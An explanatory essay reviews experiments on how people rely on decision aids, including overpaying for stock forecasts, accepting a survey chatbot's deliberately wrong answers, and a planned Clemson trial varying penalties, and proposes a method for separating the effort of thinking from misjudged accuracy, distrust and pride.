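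A few results look like the form of indifference in which people ignore even a reliable cue. When all the gremlins were honest, a hint of "black" meant a certain loss of $20, but about 17% of subjects did not pay $5 to avoid it. Only an implicit cost of at least $15 would justify this, which is hardly plausible for a choice on a screen. Subjects' estimates of the chance of a black ball after such a hint averaged about 86% instead of 100%, so some had evidently misunderstood the hint. Without those estimates, a researcher might have concluded that people knew the warning was reliable and ignored it anyway.

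### Paying too much for forecasts

Some of Ugarov and colleagues' subjects also offered money for hints that would not have changed what they did. Such offers made up 295 of the 1,242. Surveys have found similar behaviour in medicine. Ugarov and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Schwartz and others in which 73% of Americans preferred a free full-body CT scan to $1,000 in cash, although doctors do not recommend these scans for healthy people.

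Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, examined what people pay for forecasts. In their first experiment, 311 students in Osaka looked at charts of a year's prices for unnamed American stocks and forecast each price 30 days later. An exact forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error cost 1 point. Students then stated how much they would pay for advice, from 0 to 10 points, before forecasting the same ten stocks again. Depending on the group, the advice came from a machine-learning algorithm, from the average of 198 financial analysts or from the average of 233 other students. Hanaki and colleagues used the same random-price procedure as Ugarov and colleagues:

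| Source of advice | Average offer | Improvement in forecasts with advice | Change in earnings after paying | Highest offer that would have avoided a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | 0.07 | −3.08 | 0 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | 0.94 | −2.17 | 1.94 |
| Students | 3.02 | 1.21 | −1.43 | 1.11 |

(All figures are in points per forecast.)

Participants offered the most for the source of advice that helped them the least. Those who bought forecasts from the algorithm or the analysts also moved their own forecasts about 80% of the way towards the ones they bought. But little money was at stake. A typical participant in the algorithm group would have bought advice for about half of the ten stocks and lost about 15 points (90 yen), or 5% of average earnings.

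Participants made their first offers without knowing how well any source performed, so they may have guessed wrong. A second experiment, with 201 participants and 20 rounds, gave them a much better chance to learn. After every round, they saw the advice whether or not they had bought it, and how many points they would have gained or lost by relying on it entirely. Seeing the advice either way also removed curiosity as a reason to buy it. Participants earned the points they used to pay for advice, in case people in the first experiment had spent freely because the experimenters had given them the money.

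Offers declined over the 20 rounds but remained too high. One reason is that participants got better at forecasting on their own, scoring about 2 points more in the second half than in the first, so the advice helped them less. In the second half, the algorithm's advice no longer reliably improved their forecasts.

The preference for algorithms did not recur in the second experiment. Participants who read a detailed description of their source, as in the first experiment, offered an average of 3.0 points for the algorithm and 3.8 for the analysts in the first round. Participants also followed the analysts' forecasts more closely. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that people overpay for forecasts, but weak evidence that they favour algorithms.

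In the second experiment, participants raised their offers for the algorithm when it had improved their forecasts, but not when it had increased their earnings net of its price. They noticed whether the advice was accurate but neglected what it cost them. A hidden benefit, such as reassurance, might account for part of the overpayment, as might confusion about the random-price procedure, which Hanaki and colleagues acknowledge people find difficult.

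### Accepting wrong answers from a chatbot

An aid can also save people effort, and an implicit cost of thinking then leads them to use it too much. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers. Most participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others.

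In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Overall, they answered 71% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong, compared with 46% for people without it. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it.

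The payoffs make this look less like a mistake. The chatbot was right about half the time, and so were people without it. People with access to the chatbot averaged about 51% correct across its right and wrong answers, slightly more than people without it, and they probably did less work. Someone who found the questions tiresome and was not rewarded for correct answers had little reason to check the chatbot's.

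In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The others received neither pay for correct answers nor feedback:

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chatbot answers that people rejected after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct chatbot answers that people followed after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
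| Questions answered correctly without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Questions answered correctly with the chatbot available | 49.6% | 63.3% |

People with pay and feedback rejected twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed slightly more of its correct ones, so they were not just becoming more suspicious of it. But they still accepted 58% of its wrong answers, and they did no better with the chatbot than without it, whereas the other group did better with it.

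Because the same people received both pay and feedback, the experiment cannot show which mattered. Pay gives people a reason to check, while feedback can teach them that the chatbot is often wrong. But participants had little chance to learn this, because the chatbot was available for only six of the seven questions. Someone who consulted it half the time would have seen one or two wrong answers.

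Even with pay, people had little to gain by checking the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, a person who can solve every question gains an average of 10 cents and half a lottery entry by checking. Most people could not, so they had less to gain. An implicit cost of thinking could therefore explain much of the remaining acceptance of the chatbot's answers.

Two other results count against that explanation. People who knowingly accept a doubtful answer to save effort should be unsure of it, but in the third experiment people were just as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, which suggests that many believed the wrong answers. Average confidence was 82% with the chatbot available and 78% without it. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question should have made checking harder, but people followed 72% of wrong answers with the limit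 and 75% without it. This second result is weaker evidence, because consulting the chatbot also takes time, and Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as incorrect.

### A trial that varies only the penalty

A trial at Clemson University avoids the problem of combining pay with feedback. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, planned to have 400 people count objects in images under a time limit. Each correct answer earns $0.25, and each wrong one costs $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375, depending on the group. In one block of 30 images, participants can press one button to see an AI's count and another to enter it as their answer, and in another block they work without the AI. The AI is right two-thirds of the time in every group.

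Participants also estimate the AI's accuracy and earn more if their estimate is good. Before a final block, they state how much they would pay to have the AI. Chupak and colleagues last updated the trial's registry entry on September 15, 2026, about two weeks before the planned start of the main experiment, and it lists no results.

The penalties are small enough that copying the AI always earns more on average than leaving an image unanswered. Whether people should copy it or count for themselves depends on how much they dislike counting. For someone who would count correctly 90% of the time, the average earnings per image are:

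| Penalty | Copy the AI | Count the objects | Extra earned by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.125 | 12.5 cents | 21.3 cents | 8.8 cents |
| $0.25 | 8.3 cents | 20.0 cents | 11.7 cents |
| $0.375 | 4.2 cents | 18.8 cents | 14.6 cents |

If counting feels as bad as losing 10 cents, this person should copy the AI at the lowest penalty and count at the other two. Researchers could therefore estimate the implicit cost of counting from the penalty at which people switch. A group that copied the AI equally often at all three penalties might have an implicit cost above 15 cents, or might think that the AI counts better than they do. Their estimates of its accuracy would help show which explanation is right.

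The AI's first two recommendations, one correct and one off by one, also appear in random order. Some participants will start with a better impression of the AI than others, although its accuracy and the payoffs are the same for everyone. If those participants then use it more, their beliefs must be part of the reason.

### Separating implicit costs from other causes

Suppose that people turn down an aid that is better than they are. The cause could be an implicit cost, a wrong estimate of its accuracy, distrust or pride. Distrust here means that a person knows the aid's record but does not expect it to hold for the next case, or would object to the same advice less if it came from a human. Each cause leads to different predictions:

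| Reason for turning down the aid | Person's estimate of its accuracy | Change that should increase its use |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit cost | about right | make the aid easier to use or pay more for right answers |
| Misjudged accuracy | too low | show the person its full record |
| Distrust | about right for the past, lower for the next case | present the same advice as a person's |
| Pride | about right | make the alternative a stranger's answers instead of the person's own |

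In the inequality above, pride works like an implicit cost of using the aid, so larger rewards should overcome both pride and implicit costs. If the alternative to the aid is no longer the person's own answers, pride should disappear but the implicit costs should remain. People can also misjudge their own accuracy, so the experimenter should ask them to estimate it as well.

To identify an implicit cost, a researcher needs to vary the cost or the reward while holding accuracy fixed, vary accuracy while holding both fixed, and separately measure people's beliefs about accuracy. No single step is enough. For example, people who underestimate an aid's accuracy may still use it more when it becomes easier to use, so a response to cost does not show that they know how accurate the aid is.

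Together, the three steps test the explanation. Suppose people believe, correctly, that they are right 60% of the time and the aid is right 80% of the time. Using the aid then gains them 2 points on average if a right answer is worth 10 points, and 4 points if it is worth 20. If they refuse the aid at 10 points and accept it at 20, the implicit cost lies between 2 and 4 points. A perfect aid would gain them 4 points on average when a right answer is worth 10, so they should accept it. If they refuse it while believing that it is never wrong, a fixed implicit cost cannot be the reason.

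The experiments of Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues and of Elder et al. varied the aid's reliability but not the payoffs, so they do not meet this standard, whatever their participants believed. Cornelius did the opposite, varying the reward with a perfect aid. The other experiments compare as follows:

| Study | Varied cost or reward with accuracy fixed | Varied accuracy with cost and reward fixed | Measured beliefs about accuracy |
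|---|---|---|---|
| Ugarov and colleagues | no | yes | yes |
| Hanaki and colleagues | no | no | partly |
| Shaw and Nave | partly | no | no |
| Chupak and colleagues | yes | no | yes |

Hanaki and colleagues compared different sources of advice without setting their accuracy, and in the second experiment they asked participants only whether the advice would be more accurate than their own forecast. Shaw and Nave changed the time limit alone but changed pay only together with feedback, and their chatbot was right about half the time in every condition. The chemical-plant experiments of Manzey and colleagues come closer than any of these, but the researchers used new participants each time they made checking more burdensome instead of randomly assigning people to different burdens.

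The Clemson trial could meet the standard by adding one group whose AI is right 80% of the time. For the person in the example, counting would then earn only 3.8 to 6.3 cents more than copying, depending on the penalty. Someone who finds counting as bad as losing 10 cents should copy this AI at every penalty, but copy the less accurate one only at the lowest penalty. If people believed this AI was right 80% of the time and still counted at every penalty, distrust or pride would be a better explanation than the effort of counting.
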